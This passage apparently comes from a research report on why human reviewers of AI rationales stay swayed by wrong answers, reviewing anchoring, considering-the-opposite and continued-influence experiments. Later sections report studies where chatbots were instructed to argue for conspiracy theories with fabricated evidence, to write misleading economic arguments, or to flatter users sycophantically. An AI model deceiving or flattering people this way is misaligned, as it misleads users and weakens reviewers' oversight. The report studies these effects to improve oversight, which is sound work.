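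Participants each answered 48 questions over several weeks, and GPT-4 was right on 36 of them. For each question they gave their probabilities three times: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after researching the question online without generative AI. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, it suggested looking up the word it translated as "cry".

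Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Among those who received no suggestions, the odds they gave the answer rose by a factor roughly twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. The research therefore helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to turn them against a wrong answer on average. Participants finished with 74% of the questions right without the suggestions and 73% with them, while accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

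Participants' notes help to explain this. One participant checked each point in the suggestions against GPT-4's answer, reasoning that a mismatch would reveal an error. That is a sensible test if the points are well chosen, but subject experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions on the wrongly answered questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including true ones that did not settle the question.

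Others took finding nothing against the answer as support for it, which is not always a mistake. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up an objection to 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person who starts at 75% confidence should rise to about 83% after finding nothing (multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.60) and drop to about 27% after finding an objection (multiplying the odds by 0.05/0.40). Averaged over many wrong answers, confidence should fall to roughly 60%. With other numbers the fall could be smaller, but people who weigh evidence correctly should on average become less confident in wrong answers as they do research, whereas the participants became more confident.

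Confirmation bias is the natural explanation, though not the only one. Some participants may have trusted GPT-4's answers too little at first and later adjusted their trust to match its track record. Online sources may also be misleading on the same questions that a model trained on online text gets wrong. A comparison with people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help to separate these possibilities. An extended version of the paper, by Recchia and colleagues, includes such a group, but it has only ten people. They got 73% right, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small and its scores too varied to show how much GPT-4's answers distorted the research.

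A lack of motivation does not seem to explain the result. The first 67 participants earned a flat $17.50 per question. The other 39 could also earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong answers. Similarly, paying participants for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's work.

Participants in this experiment were not shown a refutation, but they could have found one themselves. Those who didn't find one ended up more confident than they had been after reading the rationale alone, so a critique that arrives after such research has more confidence to undo. In the previous section's notation, J1 can keep changing after the evaluator reads the rationale, and an experiment that presents the refutation a minute later may underestimate the problem. The evaluator may also have gathered support that the critique does not mention. If the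 reviewer looked for signs that the list is sorted and found a test file with the customer numbers in order, the critique has to outweigh that evidence too.

### Considering the opposite

The classic remedy for these errors is to make people think about how they might be wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggested asking participants, after the debriefing, to explain why the opposite of their belief might be true. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, turned this into a general strategy. They attribute several biases to people neglecting possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, a failure Francis Bacon had already noticed. They tested the strategy on how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Mussweiler and Strack describe it as effective in both cases, and cite other work in which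 people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own answer.

Mussweiler and Strack tested whether listing objections to a suggested price weakens its influence. An experimenter showed a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and car dealers and asked what it was worth, after telling half of them that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and the others 5,000. Before asking for the estimate, he also told half of the experts in each group that a friend had found the price too high (or too low) and asked them what spoke against it. Although all the experts could inspect the car, those not asked for objections gave average estimates of 2,520 marks after the low price and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043. Those asked for objections averaged 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347. Listing objections thus removed two thirds of the anchoring effect, and the remaining third was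 only marginally significant, with 15 experts for each combination of price and question.

The participants were experts who could easily think of objections, but they produced an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price and only 1.33 against the low one, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. Among those who heard the high price, people who listed more arguments tended to give lower estimates. The strategy therefore seems to depend on how much the person knows. Evaluators who rely on an AI system's rationale because they cannot check the answer are poorly placed to think of reasons against it.

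In a second experiment, Mussweiler and Strack asked 31 students how likely it was that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election, and how likely it was that an opposition politician would become a candidate. Before estimating each probability, the students compared it with a supposedly random 20% or 80%. Those who first listed three arguments for the event gave higher estimates, and those who listed three against it gave lower ones, whichever number they had seen. But the gap between estimates made after the two anchors did not change significantly. The arguments seem to have added their own influence to the anchor's without cancelling it, so they would lead to an unbiased judgment only if they happened to offset the anchor exactly. The researchers acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if the person is correcting for an influence that was never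 there.

Mussweiler and Strack expected the strategy to work because it makes people recall facts that the anchor had crowded out, but later experiments by Harris and colleagues found no sign that anchors affect recall in this way. The result with the car experts may well hold, but there is less reason to expect it elsewhere. Warning people about anchoring is not a reliable substitute. Mussweiler and Strack cite research in which people who knew about anchoring and which way it would bias them were as affected as everyone else, although explaining belief perseverance did help Ross and colleagues' participants.

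If evaluators cannot think of opposing arguments, an AI system can supply them. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with the weaker model GPT-3.5, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the answer the model gave when asked directly. On average they multiplied the odds they gave it by about 2.9, against about 5 for the others. They were more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong, and the researchers did not find that they were less accurate on the other questions, as they would be if they had come to distrust the model in general.

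This evidence is limited. The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers in advance. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the difference was not significant in the planned test, and neither group beat the model's 75%. Those who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities on average, because the model was usually right and the others trusted it more. Participants read the arguments before discussing the question with the model, whereas an evaluator has usually accepted the first argument before seeing its refutation.

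## Why corrected information keeps its influence

The best-known experiments on the continued influence effect use a report about a fire in a stationery warehouse. The psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote the report for a 1988 study, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert adapted it for the experiments that gave the effect its name. Most readers in those experiments remembered the correction but still used the withdrawn claim to explain the fire.

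### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article, *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, is the standard reference, and two earlier conference papers describe similar experiments. In *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), Johnson and Seifert gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. The first messages report an alarm, a serious fire in the storage hall, and a fire captain's suggestion that a short circuit in a closet started it. In the fifth message, a police investigator says the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Other messages mention thick, oily smoke, intense heat, explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. Near the end, the investigator reports that the closet had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty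 and never read about paint or gas.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the report, and ten asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any corrections. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the inferences that fitted the idea that the owner had carelessly stored paint and gas.

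Students who had never read about the paint made 1.3 such inferences on average. Those who had read the claim and its late correction made 3.5, although they all recalled the correction.

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, added a group that read the claim without a correction. These students made an average of 3.88 such inferences, and those who also read the correction made 3.40, which was not significantly fewer. A third group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders. Most of these students could later say what the shop sold, but they made only 1.13 such inferences on average. Having paint and gas in mind was therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the claim kept its influence because it explained something about the fire.

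That suggests giving readers another explanation could help. In a second experiment, with 81 students, some who learned that the closet was empty also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums in the storage hall. The table gives the average number of answers of each type.

| What the students read | Inferences fitting paint and gas | Inferences fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
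|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, with no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| The claim, then the correction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The claim, then the correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Only the signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction had almost no effect. When students were given arson as a replacement explanation, they made nearly as few inferences about paint and gas as students who had never read about them. But they still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as everyone else who had read the claim. The coder counted only mentions that the student did not contradict, though some of these may have come from students retelling the report.

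The fire report itself makes the false claim hard to give up, because burning paint and bursting gas cylinders explain the oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes much better than envelopes and pencils do. Readers who accept that the closet was empty have to leave these facts unexplained, and readers can reasonably suspect that the investigator's second message was the mistaken one. But the control group read about the same smoke and explosions and seldom thought of paint, so the clues mattered mainly to people who had already been offered an explanation for them.

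A later replication found a smaller effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, gave a French translation of the report to 44 people online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four explanations. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to the explanations involving paint and gas, compared with 15.8 for those who had not. Spreading the points evenly would give 15. The gap between the groups was 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

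### Two explanations

Psychologists explain these results in two main ways. In the *selective retrieval* account, memory holds both the false claim and its correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort, and people fall back on the claim whenever that effort fails. In the *model-updating* account, readers build a mental model of what happened and why. Removing the refuted cause would leave a gap in the model, so they revise it only partly and later reason from a version that still contains that cause.

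Both accounts could be true, but they call for help at different times. If people fail to retrieve the correction when they answer the questions, making it easier to recall at that point should help. If they fail to update their understanding while reading the correction, they need the help then. The arson result fits the updating account well, since arson gives people another cause to replace the one that was corrected.

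Outdated conclusions, like the explanations that survived debriefing in the firefighter experiments, can explain only part of why corrected information keeps its influence. The 1992 experiment tested the version of the updating account in which readers draw conclusions from a claim and fail to revise them all after it is corrected. It gave one group the correction immediately after the claim, before the report had mentioned any smoke, explosions or fumes. These students had little time to draw conclusions that would need revising, yet they made 4.0 inferences about paint and gas, no fewer than the students who read the correction late. They must have drawn at least some of those inferences from the paint after learning that there was none.

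The most direct test of model updating is a 2026 experiment by Hey and colleagues. Participants read a report in which one source blamed dead fish in a river on a pharmaceutical company's illegal waste, and another said the company was not at fault. A source's credibility mattered only to participants who learned of it before reading what the source said. This favours updating, because the retrieval account doesn't explain why credibility made no difference to people who learned of it afterwards but well before they had to answer. Hey and colleagues also tried to observe the mental models themselves by asking nine questions about the situation straight after the accusation and again straight after the retraction. They then waited 45 minutes before measuring how far participants still agreed with the accusation. The more the accusation persisted in the second set of answers, the more participants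 agreed with it at the end.

Some of that link is unsurprising, since both sets of questions ask about the same event. But among people who knew the sources' credibility in advance, answers given before the retraction predicted final agreement about as strongly as answers given after it, even when the analysis included both. The updating account did not predict this. Hey and colleagues infer that readers made a new version of their model without erasing the old one, and consulted both. An old version competing with a new one in memory is close to what the retrieval account describes.

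Other evidence points more clearly towards retrieval. People remember things less well after walking into another room, apparently because the mind treats the move as the start of a new event. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* (Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker, 2022) built on this finding. If a correction works by changing an existing mental model, moving to a new room before reading it should make it less effective. In an experiment with 112 students, the move made no difference. In a second experiment, in virtual reality, people who moved relied less on the false claim, although they were no less likely to charge a suspect. The researchers think the move may have separated the correction from the claim in memory, making the correction easier to recall. They also describe two brain-imaging studies by one team. The first found unusual activity in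 regions that combine information while people read corrections. The second found no such difference and pointed to retrieval.

Studies of individual differences also conflict. If revising a mental model is hard work, people who are better at updating working memory, the small store of information in current use, should be less affected by a corrected claim. In *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*, McIlhiney, Gignac and colleagues (2022) found that this updating ability was the part of executive function, the set of abilities people use to control their own thinking, that best predicted how far they resisted corrected claims. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) found no link between working memory and reliance on corrected claims among 74 students. But their two memory tests were unreliable (0.31 and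 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which makes a real link hard to detect.

Wong and colleagues also tracked the students' eye movements. Students took longer to read passages that contained a correction, even after accounting for length, and spent less time on sentences unrelated to the cause. They noticed the corrections and paid extra attention to them, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why the corrected claims kept some influence. Students with better vocabulary and comprehension relied less on those claims.

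In none of these experiments could people look back at the correction when they answered. The reviewer of the shop's code can usually keep the critique open while writing the verdict, so they do not have to remember that new customers join the end of the list. If continued influence comes mainly from failed retrieval, it should be much weaker for this reviewer than in the experiments. If it comes from the reviewer never properly revising their picture of the program, having the critique on the screen will help less, because the reviewer may agree with it and still think of the function as one that works on tidy lists.

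### How large the effect is

Two meta-analyses differ widely on how much influence misinformation keeps after it is corrected. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation in the face of correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of r = −.05 between having read a corrected falsehood and holding accurate beliefs. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) put the persistence of corrected misinformation at d = 0.75 to 1.06, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A correlation of .05 corresponds to a d of about 0.1, so the estimate in *Debunking* is seven to ten times larger.

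If the corrections had worked perfectly, a randomly chosen person who had read the falsehood and its correction would have a 50% chance of relying on the falsehood more than a randomly chosen person who had read neither. Assuming normally distributed scores, that chance is 53% with d = 0.1 and between 70% and 77% with Chan and colleagues' figures. An effect of d = 0.1 would be hard to notice in practice, while one as large as Chan and colleagues' would be a serious bias.

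The gap between the two analyses probably comes from their different mixes of studies, not from a difference in definition, since both concern what this report has called residual influence. Laboratory stories describe invented events that readers have no opinion about, and the false claim is often the only explanation available. In Chan and colleagues' analysis, uncorrected misinformation moved people by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, which is enormous for psychology. Dividing the persistence figures by these shows that roughly a third of the influence remained, close to the 30% in the minibus crash story. A claim that moved people far less to begin with would leave much less influence behind, even if the same share survived.

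Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the laboratory figures. The students who never read that the minibus passengers were elderly made no references to old age. When one group's scores barely vary like this, the division turns a modest difference into a large d. For an organisation that collects verdicts, the difference in points on its own scale is a better guide.

Researchers also disagree about whether corrections of scientific falsehoods work at all. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) found an average benefit of d = 0.19, which did not differ significantly from zero, and concluded that such corrections were on the whole unsuccessful. Other researchers contested this conclusion in 2025. Plausible values ranged from slightly harmful (−0.06) to clearly useful (0.43), so the result does not establish that corrections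 fail. The average also measures how far a correction lowers belief, not how much influence remains. And many of these corrections concern topics such as vaccines, on which people held opinions long before the experiment, whereas few reviewers have strong prior feelings about whether a list of customer numbers is sorted.

An AI system's rationale for a particular answer is more like a claim in a laboratory story, because the evaluator usually has no earlier opinion and the rationale may be the only explanation available. This is a reason to take the larger estimates seriously, but they vary greatly even for the same story about a fire. According to Kan and colleagues, more than 90% of Johnson and Seifert's participants referred to the paint and gas at least once after the correction, compared with about 30% in the original study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022),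 in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, rewrote the fire report as a series of social media posts, with background details that fitted the paint and gas less closely. Between 23% and 28% of those who read a correction recalled it and still blamed the paint or gas in at least one answer.

In a second experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers compared the fire report with a similarly structured story about a van that crashed after a music festival, which falsely claimed that the driver had been drinking. Readers of the fire report who saw no correction blamed the paint and gas about three times as often as those who saw a plain correction. For the van story, readers who saw no correction blamed drinking about 19 times as often. Each group had only about 20 people, so the second ratio is imprecise, but the correction clearly worked far better for the van story.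 The researchers had matched the length and position of the messages and could not explain the difference. A developer therefore cannot apply a percentage from the fire report to critiques of code.

### What strengthens a correction

Supplying another explanation reduces the influence of corrected information most consistently. In the minibus story, Kan and colleagues replaced the elderly passengers with schoolchildren returning from a field trip. Students who read this version averaged about 0.2 answers that relied on the passengers being old. That left about 7% of the original influence, compared with 30% after a correction without a replacement. In the burglary story, a correction that both named the false detail and replaced it brought students' answers to the level of those who had never read about a stolen minivan. But Kan and colleagues note that such complete success is the exception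 in the literature.

It is less obvious what a replacement would explain in the sorted-list case, because nobody yet knows whether the function is right, whereas a fire has happened and needs a cause. But the reviewer may know something that the false premise seemed to explain. Suppose the function has run for a year and no customer has complained of receiving two catalogues. "The list is always sorted" would explain this. A critic who only shows that the list can be out of order leaves the lack of complaints unexplained, and the reviewer may return to the old belief. A better critique would add that the library routine compares only neighbouring numbers, and that there have been no complaints because hardly any customer has registered twice.

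The replacement explanation has to be true, though. In the arson experiment, students who read about the rags after reading about the paint adopted the new explanation almost fully, making nearly as many arson inferences as students who read only about the rags (4.00 against 4.33). A critic who guesses wrongly about the library routine may therefore replace one false rationale with another.

Chan and colleagues found in 2017 that more detailed corrections reduced belief in a falsehood by more, but that more of the falsehood's influence also persisted in the same studies. Both results can hold if researchers write longer corrections for the most convincing falsehoods. Suppose a weak claim raises belief by 10 points and a short correction removes 7, while a strong claim raises it by 30 and a detailed correction removes 20. The detailed correction removes more but leaves 10 points, compared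 with 3 for the short one. The pattern across studies therefore does not show that detail does harm. To test that, an experimenter would have to pair the same claim with a short and a long correction.

Explaining how an error came about seems to add nothing to a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers told some readers of the fire report that the claim about the paint had been a mistake, others that it had been a lie, and a third group only that it was false. All three corrections worked about equally well, in both the fire story and the van story. If this carries over to AI rationales, explaining that the AI system never saw the code that fills the list will do little to correct the reader's verdict in that case. The critic would do better to describe how the program behaves.

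Corrections usually work better when they include a reminder of the false claim. Wong and colleagues had 74 students read pairs of short news passages, for example about a bushfire that someone had supposedly lit on purpose. The second passage either left the arson claim uncorrected, gave lightning as the true cause, or recalled the arson report before giving lightning as the cause. Later reliance on the original cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with the plain correction and 0.49 with the reminder. Students mentioned the change of cause in 53% of their answers with the reminder and 32% without it. The study had no group that never read the false cause, so it is unknown how much of that cause's influence remained after correction.

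Reminders are thought to work by bringing the old and new versions to mind together, so that the reader notices the conflict. Telling the reviewer that "the AI system said the list is always sorted, but new customers join the end of it" should therefore work better than saying only that new customers join the end. Without the reminder, the reviewer has to connect the correction to the rationale, and one who is reading quickly may take it for a separate remark about the database. The reminder may help less when the correction already makes clear what it is correcting. In the minibus story, naming the elderly passengers gave no further benefit once the students had read that the passengers were schoolchildren.

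The *credibility* of both the accuser and the corrector matters. In the 2026 experiment by Hey and colleagues, a more credible accuser strengthened the continued influence effect about as much as a more credible corrector weakened it, broadly as the rational account predicts. But participants who knew only the accuser's name accepted the accusation as fully as those who knew that the accuser was a respected journalist. People seem to treat an unknown source as credible by default, so an AI system may not need a strong reputation for its rationale to influence them.

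The order in which people learned these facts suggests an easy precaution. If the shop knows that the AI system often misjudges code it has not read in full, it should tell the reviewer this before showing the rationale, and say who wrote the critique before the reviewer reads it. A footnote with the same facts may come too late. A general warning about the effect can also help. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) told participants at the outset, in detail, how corrected information continues to influence readers. These participants relied less on the withdrawn claim, but the warning did not remove its influence.

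*Repetition* strengthens claims as well as corrections. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had already seen the falsehood several times. *Correcting false information in memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2011) varied how often readers saw a claim and its correction. Repeating the correction helped when the claim had been repeated, but even a strong correction did not remove the influence of a claim that readers had taken in only weakly. An AI system may claim in its summary that the list is sorted, then repeat this in a code comment and in its answer to the reviewer's follow-up question, while the critique appears only once. A critic could rebut the claim in each place, though some of its influence would probably remain.

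The evidence is mixed on whether correcting a falsehood sooner works better. Johnson and Seifert found no benefit from correcting the claim at once, but their late correction came only a few pages after the early one. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found that corrections were less effective after a longer delay. Code reviewers may wait hours or days for a critique, and a faster one would at least give them less time to build on the false premise.

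### Corrections that backfire

A correction *backfires* if it leaves people believing the falsehood more strongly than before. Fear of this has discouraged some communicators from correcting falsehoods directly. One worry is that repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar, and people mistake familiarity for truth. The other is that people defend a belief that matters to them by arguing against the correction, and end up more convinced.

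The evidence for either fear is weak. If familiarity made corrections backfire, the reminders used by Wong and colleagues should have raised reliance on the original cause, but they lowered it. Standalone corrections of unfamiliar claims, discussed earlier, did not raise belief on rating scales either. The second fear rests largely on a 2010 study by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler, in which conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none produced this reaction.

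A critic of the sorted-list rationale therefore has little reason to avoid repeating the words "always sorted". The risk that the reviewer will become defensive is probably small too, because the reviewer did not write the function, but it is greater if they have already approved it in front of colleagues.

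## Experiments that corrected AI-written falsehoods

Psychologists themselves wrote the fire report and most other stories in these experiments. More recent experiments have used falsehoods written by AI systems, and a few measured what people believed after a correction. Some researchers rebutted the AI system's claims, while others only told people that the system was unreliable or that its output was fake.

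### A chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories

The largest reversal comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. Participants then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it, and rated it again. In three of the experiments, the researchers also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

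In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When it argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points from an average of about 55. Immediately afterwards, participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably been exposed to false claims. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to identify and rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.81 points below where it had started.

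A second experiment, with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, gave a similar result. Belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 after the correction and ended 3.20 below its starting level. One participant, who was unsure whether the government controls people by spraying chemicals from aircraft, moved much more than average, from 49 to 99 after the conversation and then to 10 after the correction. The correction also reversed the effect in the fourth experiment, which used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 had raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions.

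The correction was far more specific than those in most psychology experiments because it addressed the claims each person had just heard and let them raise objections. But rebutting the false claims cannot fully explain its effect. In the first experiment, a fact-checking model rated only 26.5% of the claims supporting the theories as clearly false, and belief still rose by 10.7 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Much of the chatbot's case therefore rested on true facts selected and arranged to mislead, which rebutting the false claims would not address.

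People may have discounted everything the chatbot said, true or false, after learning that it had misled them. The second conversation may also have given them new evidence against the theory that would have persuaded them even without the first. Everyone who heard the case for a theory received both the disclosure and the rebuttal, so the experiments cannot separate these effects.

Because the correction probably contained new evidence, the right comparison is JR, the average for people who receive only the correction. The experiments had no such group, but the participants whose chatbot argued against the theory from the start are a rough substitute. Their belief fell by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, compared with 5.81 and 3.20 for those who heard the false case and then the correction. If the correction was as persuasive as a whole conversation against the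 theory, between 6 and 10 points of the false case's influence survived. That may well be an overestimate, since the correcting model only had to rebut particular claims. Still, people whose belief ends up below its starting point can be more convinced than they would have been without the falsehood.

The design probably also made the correction look more effective than it would be elsewhere. The typical conversation with GPT-4o lasted between five and six minutes, so people had little time to build on the false beliefs they formed. And because they gave their final rating immediately, the ratings don't measure how long the correction lasts.

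Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They were asked to move the same slider a third time just after confirming that they had probably been exposed to false claims. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is a minor problem in online experiments. They add that the chatbot's case for a theory raised people's belief in it but hardly affected what they would post about it, whereas people who were only trying to please the researchers would have changed both answers. But that argument applies to the persuasion, and the correction made it much clearer what participants were supposed to think.

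The correcting model also had access to the instructions telling the first chatbot to mislead, an advantage few critics will have, and participants learned that the deception was part of the experiment. When an AI system wrongly tells a reviewer that the list is always sorted, it has usually just made a mistake, so the reviewer has less reason to discard everything else it said, including its verdict on the function.

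The fourth experiment also tested the opposite case, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims of chatbots that had argued against a theory. Belief in the theory stayed low. The participants seem to have dropped some bad reasons for a conclusion while keeping the conclusion, as a reviewer should when the rationale is wrong but the function may be right. However, they had also heard plenty of accurate reasons, unlike a reviewer relying on a single premise.

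The conversations also raised people's trust in generative AI, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. The researchers measured trust only before the correction, so it is unknown whether the increase lasted.

### Rebutting an article or discrediting its author

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) report a less impressive result in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Their two experiments, with 1,223 Americans in total, included a group that never read the falsehood. The researchers put together the misleading article from ChatGPT's answers. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory.

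The article made people agree more with these statements whether its stated author was ChatGPT or a man called Alex Kennedy. In the first experiment, some participants first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and sometimes produce falsehoods. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article still influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. Placing ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", after the article also made no detectable difference.

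For the second experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT for misleading arguments that cited invented experts and statistics, and used the seven that other people had found most persuasive. One group of the 620 participants read a longer version of the passage about AI before the article. A second group read a 77-word rebuttal after the article, with common criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect. A third group read both.

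The published test statistics make it possible to estimate how much influence remained in each group. For each pair of groups, Spearing and colleagues give an F value, which is the squared difference between two averages divided by a measure of random variation. The groups were about the same size, so the square roots of the F values are proportional to the differences themselves. The value is 37.51 for the uncorrected article against the control group and 12.05 for the article plus rebuttal against the control group. The share remaining after the rebuttal is therefore about √12.05/√37.51, or 57%. The same calculation gives the other shares:

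| What participants read with the article | Share of its influence remaining |
|---|---|
| Passage about AI's unreliability, before | about 70% |
| Rebuttal of the arguments, after | about 57% |
| Both | about 24% |

Only the rebuttal and the combination significantly reduced the article's influence. The best estimate is that about a quarter of it remained after the combination, though the data are compatible with anything from none to a little over half. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination removed the influence entirely, because participants who received it did not differ significantly from the control group, but a Bayesian test favoured "no difference" by only about two to one. The rebuttal's advantage over the passage is also uncertain, since those two groups did not differ significantly.

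The rebuttal probably achieved less than the one in the conspiracy experiments because it was short and general. It did not go through the seven arguments, and it acknowledged that some people support the theory. The experiment also measured an opinion on economic policy, which someone can reasonably keep after learning that a few experts were invented.

Spearing and colleagues suspect that the passage about AI failed on its own because its readers had become suspicious of the author but did not know enough economics to find the flaws, so the arguments still looked good to them. A rebuttal gives such readers a specific claim to doubt, which fits the model-updating account described earlier. It also implies that telling the reviewer of the shop's code beforehand that the AI system often misjudges code would do little unless someone also pointed out that new customers join the end of the list.

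Discrediting a source can work better after people have read its false claim. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), people read a claim about a fictional event and relied on it less if they were told immediately afterward about the source's conflict of interest or poor record. Timing may explain the difference, but Spearing and colleagues note that the stories in the 2024 study concerned everyday matters, such as why a restaurant closed. Readers who become suspicious of such a claim can easily think of other explanations.

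### Warnings about fake videos

A *deepfake* is an AI-made video that appears to show someone saying or doing something they did not. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a video they know is a deepfake. In all three experiments the warning came before the video, so warned participants could have discounted the content from the start and had no earlier belief to correct.

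In the second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In a control group, the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession, and the average rating was −0.29. The average was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", so about 37% of the confession's influence remained.

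A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating almost as much, to 0.73, but people who read it were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think that this video was fake. They seem to have become warier of the evidence in general, which would be a problem if the video were real. The same reminder also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched a real recording of the confession.

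People who didn't believe the warning accounted for only some of the remaining influence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the specific warning agreed that the video was fake, yet their average guilt rating was 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Asked to explain their verdict, 28 of the 52 relied on what Carter had said in the video, much like the reviewer who agrees that the list is not always sorted but still approves the function.

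Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an alternative explanation. Carter is a fictional character in a fictional video, and participants had almost no other evidence for judging him. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as cinema audiences do. The experiment also asked whether Carter was guilty, and a fake confession does not show that he is innocent. The reasonable answer would have been "impossible to say", but people may be reluctant to say so when an experimenter asks for a judgment.

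A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a warning works better if viewers also distrust the person in the video. Its two experiments had 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a hit-and-run accident, and all but the control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman claims to have seen a local politician driving the car. As before, the warning came before the video, and it added that the content was "likely to be false".

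In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the bad reputation each lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but together they only halved the effect the video had on unwarned viewers who heard the witness introduced as a respected doctor. Every group that saw the video rated the politician guiltier than the control group did.

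The warning lowered guilt ratings more when the witness was a doctor, presumably because people who already distrusted the witness had less belief to lose. An earlier attempt to vary her credibility with a British or an Indian accent had backfired. British participants believed the Indian-accented version more, perhaps because they were better at noticing flaws in an artificial voice with a familiar accent.

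Warning people about the video and discrediting the witness both attack the source, so neither told participants who had been driving. Together they left about half the influence. In the economics experiment, combining an attack on the source with a rebuttal of the content left roughly a quarter. These figures are rough and come from different materials, so they don't allow a firm comparison, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that people give up a causal explanation more readily when they have another to replace it.

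### Labels on a flattering chatbot

A warning label can change what people think of an AI system without changing what they do with its advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a *sycophantic* chatbot, which flatters and agrees with its users. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the conversation throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

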